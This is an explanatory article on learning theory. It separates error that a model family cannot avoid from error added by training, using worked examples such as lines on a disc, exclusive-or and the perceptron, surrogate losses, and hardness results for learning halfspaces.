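# Poor model families and poor fit: telling what a predictor cannot represent from what its training failed to find

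## What is the difference between a poor model family and a poor fit?

Machine learning builds predictors from examples. A predictor takes an input, such as the text of an email, and returns an answer, such as "spam" or "not spam". Its answers depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them until the answers agree with examples that someone has labeled correctly. A trained predictor can still be wrong much of the time, either because no setting of the parameters expresses the right rule or because a good setting exists but training ended at another one. The remedies for these two problems have little in common. More examples and longer training cannot fix a design that cannot express the rule, while a bigger design may waste money if the present one already has a good setting.

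A model family is the set of all predictors that can be obtained by varying the parameters of one design. The straight lines that divide a plane in two are a family, and so are the functions that a neural network of a given shape can compute. The concept, or target, is the true rule that assigns each input its correct label. The input distribution gives the frequency of each input. Error is always weighted by that frequency, so a spam filter that fails on ordinary newsletters has a much higher error than one that fails on a rare message format.

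Training error is the share of the training examples that a predictor gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong on fresh examples from the same distribution, and it estimates the true error, which is the share over the whole distribution. We can't compute the true error directly because we don't have the whole distribution, so training minimizes the training error instead. Neal (2019) explains in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that a predictor can do better than another on the training sample but worse on new inputs because it overfits, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the sample too closely.

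### A straight line and a wrong radius

A model family is poor for a task when even its best member does badly. Suppose points are scattered over a sheet of paper and labeled "inside" if they lie within a certain circle around the center, and "outside" otherwise. The model family is the set of straight lines, each marking everything on one side of it "inside". Every such line cuts off part of the disc, takes in some area beyond it, or both. A million more examples would identify the best line more precisely, but they wouldn't lower its error. The lowest error that any member of a family G achieves on the input distribution is called the best-in-family error, usually written opt(G), and in this example it is high.

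Suppose the family consists of circles around the center of the sheet instead of lines, with the radius as the only parameter. This family contains the concept, because the circle with the right radius has zero error. But if the true radius is 5 and training returns 3, the predictor mislabels every point in the ring between the two circles. A poor fit is a trained model whose error, like this one's, is well above the best-in-family error.

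A wrong radius can come from too few examples. One sensible training procedure picks the smallest circle that encloses every example labeled "inside". This circle is never larger than the true one, so its mistakes all fall in a ring just within the true boundary. For the ring to hold more than a fraction ε of the input distribution, all n examples must have fallen outside it, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). This probability is at most δ once n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε, so about 300 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Students prove this bound in a homework problem from Princeton's 2016 course *Theoretical Machine Learning*. A wrong radius can also come from a search that stops early. If the procedure starts at radius 1, moves outward in small steps, and reaches its computing limit at radius 3, no number of examples will help.

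The two failures can also occur together, as when even the best line would fit the data poorly and the chosen line fits worse still. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the source of the wording used here, calls both "poor models", so it helps to say "family" or "fit" each time.

### The excess error in three parts

Some error is unavoidable because the input does not determine the label. For example, if two people receive the same newsletter and one marks it as spam while the other reads it, no predictor that sees only the text can be right for both. The error that even the best conceivable predictor makes is called the noise floor, or Bayes error. Any error above that floor is called excess error, and it can be attributed to the choice of model family or to the training run.

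Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet divided the excess error into three parts in 2007. The division needs four predictors. Call b the best conceivable predictor, with no restriction on its form. Call g the best member of the family G. Call m the member of G that has the lowest error on the training sample. And call t the predictor that training in fact returns, which may fall short of m because the search was approximate. Write R for the true error of each. Then

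R(t) − R(b) = [R(g) − R(b)] + [R(m) − R(g)] + [R(t) − R(m)].

The equation holds because the intermediate terms cancel. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, averages each bracket over the random choice of training sample and names it. The approximation error, R(g) − R(b), comes from restricting the search to G. The estimation error, R(m) − R(g), comes from minimizing error on a finite sample rather than on the whole distribution. The optimization error, R(t) − R(m), comes from not reaching the minimum on the sample.

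Suppose a spam filter has a true error of 9%. The noise floor is 1%, the best filter in the family would have an error of 4%, and the filter with the lowest training error would have an error of 6%. The excess error of 8 points then consists of 3 points of approximation error, 2 of estimation error and 3 of optimization error. A better family could remove at most the 3 points of approximation error. The other 5 points are poor fit, and removing them requires finding a better filter in the same family.

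A poor family raises the approximation error, while a poor fit raises the other two terms. The best-in-family error R(g), which is opt(G) when R counts mistakes, includes the noise floor as well as the approximation error, so it can be high on a task where every other family would do equally badly. Only the part above the floor is a reason to change the design. When the input always determines the label, as with the circle, the floor is zero and the best-in-family error equals the approximation error.

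Overfitting and undertraining are both poor fits, even though one looks like too much training and the other like too little. In both cases, a better predictor was available at another setting of the same parameters. Overfitting is mostly estimation error, because the predictor that did best on the sample was not the one that does best on the distribution. Undertraining is optimization error. A standard illustration, which Neal reproduces, draws curves through noisy points from a sine wave. A straight line has a high error on old and new points alike because no member of its family can follow the wave. A very flexible curve runs through every training point and does badly on new ones. If the flexible curves are polynomials of high degree, though, their family also includes gentler curves of lower degree, some of which follow the wave well. The flexible curve is then a bad choice from a good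 family.

The word "underfitting" is ambiguous. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, use it for a model family that is too small. Practitioners also use it for any model with a high training error, including an undertrained model from an excellent family.

### What changes as the family, the sample and the tolerance grow

Bottou and Bousquet treat learning as a budget problem. Whoever trains a model chooses the size of the family, the number of examples n, and a tolerance ρ, which is how far above its minimum the training error may still be when the search stops. The limits are the number of examples available and the computing time. Their account of the typical effect of each choice comes to this:

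| | Larger family | More examples | Looser tolerance ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | falls | no effect | no effect |
| Estimation error | rises | falls | no effect |
| Optimization error | no fixed direction | no fixed direction | rises |
| Computing time | rises | rises | falls |

Only changing the model family changes the approximation error, which is the reason to identify a poor family before collecting more data. The optimization error also matters, as the last row shows. Extra examples lower the estimation error but lengthen each pass over the sample, so reaching the same optimization error is likely to take more computation, as *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) also notes.

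When data are scarce and computing time is plentiful, ρ can be made so small that the optimization error nearly vanishes, leaving the tradeoff between approximation and estimation. Bottou and Bousquet call this small-scale learning. When computing time runs out before the data do, a rough search over many examples can work better than a careful search over few. For families that are linear in d parameters and trained on n examples, they bound the sum of estimation and optimization error by a constant times the sum ρ + √(d/n). With 100 parameters and a million examples, the square root is 0.01, and making ρ much smaller than that barely lowers the bound. They also showed that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters from one randomly chosen example at a time, is among the worst of four methods at minimizing training error but among the best at reaching a low error on new data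 in limited time.

Of the table's entries, the claim that estimation error rises with the size of the family has held up least well. Theory supports it in that the standard guarantees weaken as the family grows, but a weaker guarantee does not imply a larger error. Neal collects evidence that wider neural networks often do better on new data than narrower ones, and in Neal's own experiments, predictions became less sensitive to the training run as width increased. "Typical" is the right word in the table, though it may be too strong for large neural networks.

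Large networks also make it harder to separate estimation error from optimization error. Bottou and Bousquet assume, for simplicity, that one predictor m has the lowest training error. But a big network may reach zero training error at many different settings, and Brown and Ali (2024) point out in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that such minimizers can differ in their true error. Which of them counts as m is then a matter of convention. The choice changes how the error is divided between the two terms but not their sum, which is always R(t) − R(g), the difference in true error between the trained model and the best in the family. Poor family can therefore be separated from poor fit more clearly than estimation error can be separated from optimization error.

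### Two ways to measure the optimization error

The optimization error, R(t) − R(m), can be negative. In the spam filter example, the filter with the lowest training error makes 6% errors on new mail, partly because it has overfitted. If stopping the search early produces a filter with a true error of 5%, the optimization error is −1 percentage point. That filter fits the training mail less well but makes fewer errors on new mail, which is why early stopping is a common practice.

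*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of deep learning theory, measures optimization error on the training sample. It defines this error as R̂(t) minus the lowest value of R̂ in the family, where R̂ is training error. The difference can never be negative. For the early-stopped filter, it might be 2% minus 0.5%, or 1.5 points, whereas the other definition gave minus 1 point for the same run.

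The three terms then no longer add up exactly to the excess error. Let D be the largest gap between training error and true error, in either direction, over all members of the family. The true error of t is at most R̂(t) + D. By definition, R̂(t) is the lowest training error plus the optimization error, and the lowest training error is at most R̂(g), which is at most R(g) + D. Together, these bounds show that the excess error is at most the approximation error plus the optimization error plus 2D. This bound is often loose, since D depends on the member with the largest gap, and training may never have come close to that member.

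The 2007 version accounts exactly for where the error on new data came from, but it requires the true errors of predictors that nobody has. The version of Jiao and colleagues measures only how well the search worked, and it can be bounded in practice. When the loss cannot go below zero, the optimization error is at most the training loss, so a model with nearly zero training loss has almost no optimization error.

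### Bias and variance are a different split

Many textbooks divide error into bias and variance. These differ from approximation and estimation error, although readers often treat the two pairs as the same, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf explicitly equate them. Bias and variance are defined by training the same design on many different samples and averaging the resulting predictions at each input. Under squared error, bias is the squared distance between that average and the best possible prediction, and variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around the average. Brown and Ali proved, for squared error and a wider class of losses, that bias equals the approximation error plus one part of the estimation error, and that variance equals the rest of the estimation error plus the optimization error. The two splits coincide for ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting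 a line, which may explain the confusion.

The discrepancy between bias and approximation error is serious when telling a poor family from a poor fit, because a poor family can have zero bias. Brown and Ali's example is the regression stump, a predictor with a single step, which gives one value to the left of a threshold and another to the right. The average of two stumps with different thresholds has two steps, so it is not a stump and can fit the data better than any stump does. The part of the estimation error that counts toward bias is then negative and can cancel the approximation error. In their experiment with regression trees, bias fell to zero once the trees were more than six levels deep, even though the best possible tree of that depth still had some error.

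### Exclusive-or and the perceptron

The oldest well-known example of the distinction involves the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its single-layer form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, this means dividing the cases with a straight line. Exclusive-or is the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its four cases sit at the corners of a square, with the 1s at diagonally opposite corners, and no straight line separates those two corners from the other two. A line can get at most three of the four cases right, so if all four are equally common, the best-in-family error is 25%.

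Training did not cause this failure. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) recounts that there was already a learning rule guaranteed to find the right weights whenever they existed. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who analyzed the limits of such networks in a 1969 book, had also pointed out a solution, which was to add a layer of hidden units between input and output. Exclusive-or needs only one hidden unit, which switches on only when both inputs are 1 and then subtracts 2 from the sum that reaches the output. With weights of 1 on the direct connections and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit receives 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases and answers correctly in each. Supplying "both inputs are 1" as a third input would also work, without any hidden unit, so the encoding of the input is as much a part of the design as the network is.

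Adding hidden units let networks represent exclusive-or, but training was no longer guaranteed to find the right weights, and no equally powerful learning rule was known for these larger networks. Rumelhart and colleagues offered back-propagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This procedure can stop at a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves even though a better one exists further away. They trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times and reached a local minimum twice, both times in a network with two hidden units. In the case they describe, after 6,587 presentations of each pattern, the network was right on two patterns and returned 0.5, halfway between the possible answers, on the other two. Further training increased the weights but did not improve the answers.

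That stuck network is a clear example of a poor fit. Other runs of the same architecture had solved the problem, so the family was adequate. The training sample contained all four possible inputs, so there was no estimation error, and all the remaining error was optimization error. Rumelhart and colleagues report that a larger step size was enough to get the network unstuck.

They judged such traps to be rare, and an experiment by Yves Chauvin, a student in their laboratory, showed that network size affected how easily training succeeded. With two hidden units, training took about 245 presentations on average to reach a set level of accuracy; with 32, it took about 120. Two hidden units are enough to represent exclusive-or, so the other thirty shortened training without being needed to represent the solution.

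## How much error does a family that is too simple force?

For exclusive-or, counting four cases was enough to show that the best straight line gets 25% wrong. When the inputs fill a whole region, finding the family's lowest error takes some calculation, and training may well return a worse member than the best. A circular region is simple enough that we can calculate exactly both the error the family forces and the error training adds.

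### Learning without assuming that the family is right

The classical theory of learning, which Leslie Valiant founded in 1984, assumes that the family contains the concept to be learned. In this realizable case, a learner must bring its error close to zero. *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994) dropped the assumption. It called the learning "agnostic" because the algorithm's designer no longer assumes that the labels follow a simple rule. Nobody can then guarantee a small error, so the learner must instead bring its error close to the lowest that the family allows.

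An agnostic learner for a family G receives two tolerances, ε and δ. For any distribution of labeled examples, it must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose error is at most opt(G) + ε. Here error is the fraction of inputs misclassified, and opt(G) is the best-in-family error. The number of examples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ, and an efficient learner's running time must also be polynomial in both. If opt(G) is 39% and ε is 1%, a predictor that errs on 40% of inputs meets the requirement. In the realizable case, opt(G) is zero, so the error must be at most ε.

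Kearns and colleagues call G the touchstone class because it is the standard for judging the learner's predictor. The predictor itself may come from a larger family, which sometimes makes it easier to find, much as extra hidden units shortened training on exclusive-or.

If computing time is unlimited, picking the member with the lowest training error is enough. Let D again be the largest gap between training error and true error over all members. The chosen member's true error is at most opt(G) + 2D, so a sample large enough to reduce D to ε/2 meets the requirement.

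The sample has to be much larger than in the realizable case, though. Hsieh's lecture slides *Nonlinear mapping, Model complexity* (2019) give the standard bound. For a family of M members and N examples, the chance that any member's training error and true error differ by more than γ is at most 2M·e^(−2γ²N). With a million candidate lines, coming within 1 percentage point of the best one with 95% confidence takes about 350,000 examples by this bound. If one of the million were perfect, about 1,700 examples would be enough to get an error of at most 1% with the same confidence, because a single mistake would rule a candidate out. Without a perfect candidate, the learner has to compare error rates that may differ by only a point.

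### The best line for a disc

Points are spread uniformly over a disc of radius 1, and a point is positive if it lies within 1/√2 (about 0.707) of the center. The inner disc has half the area of the outer one, so a predictor that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong 50% of the time. The noise floor is zero, so all of the best-in-family error is approximation error.

Take a line at distance t from the center and let the side with the center count as positive. Write A for the share of all points that lie beyond the line, and B for the share that lie beyond it and also in the inner disc. The line gets those B positives wrong. It also gets the negatives on the center's side wrong, and their share is ½ − (A − B). Its error is therefore

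E(t) = ½ + 2B − A.

Moving the line slightly outward changes the answer from negative to positive for every point in the thin strip it crosses. This lowers the error as long as more than half of the strip lies in the inner disc, so at the best position the inner disc covers exactly half of the chord that the line cuts from the outer disc. The line's chords in the inner and outer discs have lengths 2√(½ − t²) and 2√(1 − t²), so the condition is 4(½ − t²) = 1 − t², which gives t = 1/√3, or about 0.577.

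The part of a disc of radius r beyond a line at distance t from its center has area r²·arccos(t/r) − t√(r² − t²). Dividing by π, the area of the outer disc, gives A = 0.1540 and B = 0.0229 for the best line. Its error is 0.5 + 0.0458 − 0.1540 = 0.392, or 39.2%. The exact value is ½ − arcsin(⅓)/π. Most of the mistakes are outer-ring points on the center's side of the line, which make up 36.9% of all points. The rest are the inner-disc points that the line cuts off, which make up 2.3% of all points.

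No line can do much worse than a coin toss either. As the line moves out from the center, the error falls from 50% to 39.2% and then rises back to 50% at the edge of the disc. Swapping the answers on the two sides of the line turns an error of E into 1 − E, so every line misclassifies between 39.2% and 60.8% of the points.

In three dimensions, when the inner ball holds half the volume of the outer one, the same steps give the best plane an error of 43.4%. The error approaches 50% as the number of dimensions grows, because a flat boundary depends only on position along one direction, and that position carries less and less information about distance from the center.

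### Polygons, circles and one extra feature

A centered regular polygon with k sides is a richer shape than a line. Let the predictor answer "positive" inside the polygon. The strip argument applies to each side, so the best size is the one at which half the length of each side lies in the inner disc. If α is half the angle, in radians, that this inner stretch spans as seen from the center, then tan α = ½·tan(π/k). In the sum of the areas the other trigonometric terms cancel, and the error comes to

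kα/π − ½.

The error is 9.0% for a square (α = 0.4636), 2.0% for an octagon (α = 0.2042), and 0.5% for a polygon with 16 sides. Doubling the number of sides cuts the error to roughly a quarter, but no polygon reaches zero error, because positive and negative points meet all along the circle.

If there is a gap between the two classes, a polygon can separate them perfectly. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) place one class on a circle of radius r₁ and the other on a larger circle of radius r₂ around the same center. A boundary made of straight segments then needs at least π/arccos(r₁/r₂) segments to separate them. For radii 1 and 3, three segments are enough; for radii 1 and 1.01, it takes 23. The number grows very quickly with dimension. Suppose the radii are 1 and 3 and the boundary must stay within 0.1 of the sphere halfway between them. By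 their argument, a boundary in 21 dimensions then needs tens of millions of flat pieces.

If the predictor receives x² + y² as an input along with x and y, the rule "x² + y² is less than ½" becomes linear, and the predictor can represent it with zero error. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe this as lifting the plane onto a bowl-shaped surface, where a flat cut separates the middle from the rim. The predictor is still linear in its inputs, but the regions it can represent in the original plane now include discs as well as half-planes. This approach depends on knowing which feature to add. Without that knowledge, one can add all products of the inputs up to some degree, but Hsieh points out that this requires more computation and increases the risk of overfitting. With 100 inputs, there are 5,151 such features up to degree two, counting the constant, and 176,851 up to degree three.

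Now suppose the family is centered circles and training returns a radius of 0.8. The predictor is wrong in the ring between radii 0.707 and 0.8, which covers 0.64 − 0.50, or 14%, of the disc. A radius of 0.6 also gives 14% error. Setting the radius to 0.707 would remove all of this error, but the octagon's 2% can't be reduced without changing the family.

| Predictor | Error | Best in its family | Poor fit |
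|---|---|---|---|
| Best line | 39.2% | 39.2% | 0 |
| Any line through the center | 50.0% | 39.2% | 10.8 points |
| Best centered square | 9.0% | 9.0% | 0 |
| Best centered octagon | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 |
| Centered circle of radius 0.8 | 14.0% | 0% | 14.0 points |
| Best linear rule with x² + y² added | 0% | 0% | 0 |

### What training returns inside the wrong family

So far the best line has come from geometry, but training would not find it. The number of mistakes changes only when the line passes over a point, so a search has no slope to follow. In practice training minimizes a smooth substitute, called the surrogate loss. Logistic regression, the most common method for linear rules, computes a score s = w·x + b from the weights w and b and converts it into a probability. With y = +1 for positive labels and −1 for negative ones, its loss on a point is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The loss is small when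 the score has the right sign and a large magnitude, and it keeps growing as a score with the wrong sign moves further from zero.

Suppose training has the whole distribution to work with and minimizes the average logistic loss perfectly. Let w and b be parameters that reach the minimum. The two discs look the same after half a turn, so −w and b have the same average loss. The loss is convex, so the midpoint between these two settings has a loss no higher than the average of theirs. That midpoint is w = 0 with the same b, a rule that ignores the input. Since half the points are positive, the best b is also zero, and strict convexity makes this the only minimum. Logistic regression therefore returns a probability of 50% everywhere. Converting that probability to a yes-or-no answer gives the same answer for every point, which is wrong on 50% of them. The family accounts for 39.2 percentage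 points of this error, and poor fit accounts for the other 10.8.

More data doesn't help. On a finite sample, chance moves the weights slightly away from zero. A larger sample brings the fitted probabilities closer to 50%, typically to within a few tenths of a percentage point with a million examples, but it doesn't fix the position of the line along which they cross 50%. That line can fall anywhere, so the error can be anything from 39.2% to 60.8%.

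The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), is another common surrogate, and it fails in a different way. If no score on the disc exceeds 1 in absolute value, the loss on each point is 1 − ys. By symmetry, the average of ys is zero for every linear score, so all such rules have an average loss of exactly 1, and no linear rule has a lower one. The best line, the worst line and the constant answer therefore tie for the minimum, and incidental details of the training procedure determine which one it selects.

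The excess error in these cases comes from minimizing one loss and judging the result by another. The usual causes of poor fit are absent, because the sample is unlimited and the search reaches its minimum. If the result were also judged by logistic loss, the constant prediction would be the best member of the family and there would be no poor fit. Kearns and colleagues define opt(G) for any loss for this reason, and a claim that a family or a fit is poor needs the loss stated with it.

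Adding x² + y² as an input fixes this problem too. Every wrong answer has a logistic loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, so an average loss of 0.01 means the error is at most 1.4%. With the extra input, training can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, which eliminates the mistakes. With straight lines alone, the lowest possible loss is 0.693, where the same bound allows any error up to 100%. A surrogate loss is a good stand-in for the error when it can get close to zero, which a wrong family often prevents.

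The econometrician Halbert White gave the general result for training by likelihood in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). When no member of the family generates the data, the estimate still converges, under fairly mild conditions, to the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth as the sample grows. This divergence is the average, over the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. The result covers logistic regression, whose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. More data brings the estimate closer to the member with the smallest divergence, even if that member makes many mistakes.

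Because this average runs over the input distribution, the best member of a wrong family depends on where the inputs fall, and the best member for one set of inputs may be a bad one for another. Suppose all inputs come from one quarter of the disc, the wedge within 45 degrees of the positive horizontal axis. Within that wedge, the boundary of the best square is a single side, so a vertical line at distance 0.632 errs on only 9.0% of the points. Over the full disc, the same line errs on 39.4%. If the family contains the concept, the correct circle stays correct wherever the inputs come from.

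### When the surrogate picks nearly the worst member

On the disc, the surrogate raises the error by 10.8 points, but in general the increase can be much larger. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with four points on a line. In one version, 49.5% of the inputs sit at +0.005 with positive labels, 49.5% at −0.005 with negative labels, 0.5% at +1 with negative labels, and 0.5% at −1 with positive labels. The rule "positive to the right of zero" misclassifies 1% of the inputs.

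By symmetry the fitted score is a multiple of the position, wx. Making w slightly positive improves the scores of the 99% near zero by 0.005 per unit of w and worsens the scores of the outlying 1% by 1 per unit. Averaged over all the data, the improvement is 0.00495 per unit and the worsening is 0.01. So the average loss falls when w goes negative, and the fitted rule is "positive to the left of zero", with an error of 99%. This happens under every convex loss that slopes downward at a score of zero, including the logistic and hinge losses. The family is good, since its best rule has an error of 1%. The other 98 percentage points are due to poor fit, and no amount of data would remove them.

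The worst-case error largely depends on how close most of the data lies to the boundary. Suppose that all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, and that some linear rule gets all but a share ν of them right with a margin of at least M, meaning that they lie at least M from its boundary. Ben-David and colleagues show that the rule with the lowest hinge loss then has an error of at most (1 + 1/M)·ν. With a margin of 0.1 and ν at 1%, this bound is 11%. They also prove that no convex loss can guarantee less than half of this bound as long as it stays below 50%, so the hinge loss is close to the best convex choice in the worst case. The logistic loss behaves much the same when margins are small, while the worst case for the exponential loss grows exponentially in 1/M. In the four-point example, the margin is 0.005 and the hinge bound is 201%, which guarantees nothing.

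Many textbooks state that minimizing a suitable surrogate loss also minimizes the number of mistakes. The theorem applies when the loss is classification-calibrated and the family includes the best possible predictor for that loss. Ben-David and colleagues stress that the second condition fails in the agnostic setting. There is seldom reason to believe that it holds for a linear rule on real data.

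### Why a nearly best line is hard to find

Instead of using a surrogate, one could look directly for the line with the fewest mistakes. This is easy if some line makes no mistakes. Each example gives one inequality, y(w·x + b) ≥ 1, which is linear in the unknowns w and b. Linear programming finds a solution to these inequalities, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of examples and dimensions.

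If no line separates the classes, the inequalities contradict each other. The task is then to violate as few of them as possible, and the number violated is neither linear nor convex in the unknowns. In the plane, it is possible to check every split, because lines can split 1,000 points in at most 999,002 ways. In 100 dimensions, flat boundaries can split 1,000 points in more than 10^139 ways. That number alone doesn't prove the problem is hard, since a clever method might avoid checking every split. The proofs of hardness all depend on assumptions about other problems.

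Kearns and colleagues proved an early result of this kind for conjunctions, rules such as "positive if features 2, 5 and 9 are all present", which are a special kind of linear separator. Their proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every object. They build a feature for each set and a negative example for each object. Including a feature in the conjunction makes it correctly reject the negative examples for every object in that set, but also wrongly reject one positive example. The examples are weighted so that the best conjunction rejects all the negative examples using the fewest features, which gives the smallest cover. An efficient learner that must return a nearly best conjunction could therefore solve set cover efficiently, which is impossible unless RP = NP, meaning that randomized algorithms can quickly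 solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that RP and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

Finding the best short approximation to the rule that produced the labels is still intractable when the learner is given that exact rule and has nothing left to infer. Kearns and colleagues conclude that the difficulty may lie less in learning than in optimization.

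Their theorem restricts the learner to conjunctions. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) proves a result for linear separators, or halfspaces, that allows the learner to return any form of predictor. If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing on all distributions, even when the best halfspace has a very small error. This holds even if that error shrinks toward zero as the dimension d grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of 1/d. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and one of the problems is to estimate the length of its shortest nonzero vector.

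Tiegel's construction starts with points that look Gaussian but lie in thin parallel layers stacked along a secret direction, with labels that alternate from layer to layer. A polynomial in the position along that direction can change sign between layers and so get nearly all labels right. As with the disc, using all products of the coordinates up to the polynomial's degree as features turns this polynomial into a halfspace in a much higher-dimensional space. The family therefore contains a good predictor. But the labels look random to anyone who can't find the secret direction, and finding it would solve the lattice problem.

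The boundary between easy and hard is close to zero error. Tiegel notes that the problem remains easy when opt(G) is at most on the order of (log d)/d. At this rate, about one in d samples of d examples is clean, meaning that it contains no exception to the best halfspace. An algorithm can therefore find a good halfspace in reasonable time by drawing many samples, running linear programming on each, and testing the results on fresh data. When opt(G) is slightly larger, clean samples are too rare for this to work.

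Much of this literature is about adversarial label noise, where an adversary flips a share of the labels in the most harmful way. Its results also apply to poor families, because the two problems are the same for the learner. The labels on the disc are exactly what one would see if the best line gave the true labels and an adversary had flipped 39.2% of them. A conference tutorial, *Agnostic Learning*, also describes the field as learning with arbitrary or even adversarial noise.

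Restricting the inputs makes the problem somewhat easier. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a known algorithm comes within ε of the best halfspace's error in time d^(O(1/ε²)), which is polynomial for a fixed ε but impractical for a small one. Tiegel shows, under the same lattice assumption, that the exponent can't be much better. The most recent result covers an even simpler family, halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error within 1/(log d)^(½+c) of opt(G), for any constant c above zero. The proof assumes that no algorithm solves Learning With Errors (LWE), the problem of telling noisy linear equations with a hidden solution from purely random ones, in time 2^(d^(1−c)) for any constant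 c above zero.

Several results from the autumn of 2026 bear on this assumption. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solves some forms of LWE in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)), where n is the dimension. This is subexponential, but n/ln ln n eventually outgrows n^(1−c) for every constant c > 0, so it doesn't contradict Huang and Juba's assumption. Tiegel's proof, too, only has to exclude running times whose exponent grows no faster than n^(1−c). Anthropic also found a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which a group of cryptographers assessed. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack doesn't extend to unstructured lattices, the kind that matters for halfspaces, and other findings from the same work strengthen the case for them. None of the hardness results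 used here assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026.

All of these theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every pattern of labels, and particular problems can be much easier. For example, Kearns and colleagues give an efficient agnostic learner for step functions of a single numerical input, with a limited number of steps and error measured by squared error. It builds the best fit with j steps from the best fits with j − 1 steps on shorter stretches of the data, so it doesn't have to try every combination.

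A looser guarantee is also possible in high dimension. Huang and Juba report that, for Gaussian inputs and boundaries through the origin, the best polynomial-time algorithms achieve an error of at most a constant times opt(G). Minimizing a convex surrogate doesn't guarantee even that, because the ratio of its error to opt(G) can grow without limit as opt(G) shrinks. A constant multiple is useful when the best halfspace errs on one input in a thousand, but it has little use for a family as poor as lines on the disc, because 1.3 times 39.2% is already more than the error of a coin toss.

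## How can one prove that a family can or cannot represent a concept?

The hardness theorems for halfspaces concern the search for a good member of a family, not whether one exists. One can prove that a good member exists by construction, which means writing down parameters and checking that they work. Proving that none exists requires ruling out every setting of the parameters, and there are usually infinitely many. Impossibility proofs do this by finding a property that every member of the family has and the concept lacks.

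### Exclusive-or step by step

A linear separator with two inputs computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers 1 when the score is above zero. Exclusive-or places four requirements on the weights:

| Input | Correct answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |

Adding the top two requirements gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, and adding the bottom two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no weights can satisfy both.

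Every linear score s satisfies s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1). Exclusive-or needs the left side to be at most zero and the right side to be positive, so no linear score can represent it. The proof doesn't depend on the training method, the amount of data or the size of the weights. It also covers logistic regression, because thresholding an increasing function of the score still divides the plane with a straight line.

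For a larger family, a construction settles the matter. Many modern networks use units that compute σ(z) = max(0, z), called rectified linear units or ReLUs. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, give a formula that for two input bits with sum t comes to

1 − 2σ(t) + 4σ(t − 1).

Its values at t = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, −1 and 1, so it is negative only when exactly one input is 1. Two hidden units are therefore enough. The general formula adds one unit for each further bit to continue the zigzag, so P units can compute the parity of P bits.

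Counting can also prove that a family cannot represent some concepts, without identifying which ones. There are 2^1000 ways to label 1,000 points in the plane, and lines can produce fewer than a million of them, so they cannot produce the vast majority. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on deep learning theory, describes a similar gap for some shallow circuits, where counting proves that large separations exist but researchers can show only much smaller ones for explicit functions.

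### What universal approximation leaves out

Given enough hidden units, neural networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. George Cybenko proved a version of this universal approximation theorem in 1989. Jiao and colleagues note that the result holds for any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

When a ReLU network has a single input, each unit adds one bend to the output, so n units can produce n straight pieces that join points on the target's graph. If the input runs from 0 to 1 and the target's slope stays between -1 and 1, n pieces of equal width are within 1/(2n) of the target everywhere, so 50 units are enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

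The theorem covers networks of all sizes taken together. Networks of one fixed size form their own family, whose best-in-family error may still be high. In *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning*, Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap (2026) therefore separate the question of whether the error vanishes as the family grows from the questions of how fast it falls and how to construct a good approximation.

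The required size can be very large. Jiao and colleagues describe a result of Dmitry Yarotsky's in which the error falls roughly as the number of parameters to the power −s/d, where d is the number of inputs and s is the number of derivatives the target is known to have. With s = 1 and d = 10, halving the guaranteed error takes about 1,000 times as many parameters. That rate applies to every function in a broad class, and some functions are much easier to approximate. Andrew Barron found a class, defined by a condition on the function's frequencies, for which the error falls as the number of hidden units to the power −½ regardless of the number of inputs, so halving the error takes only four times as many units.

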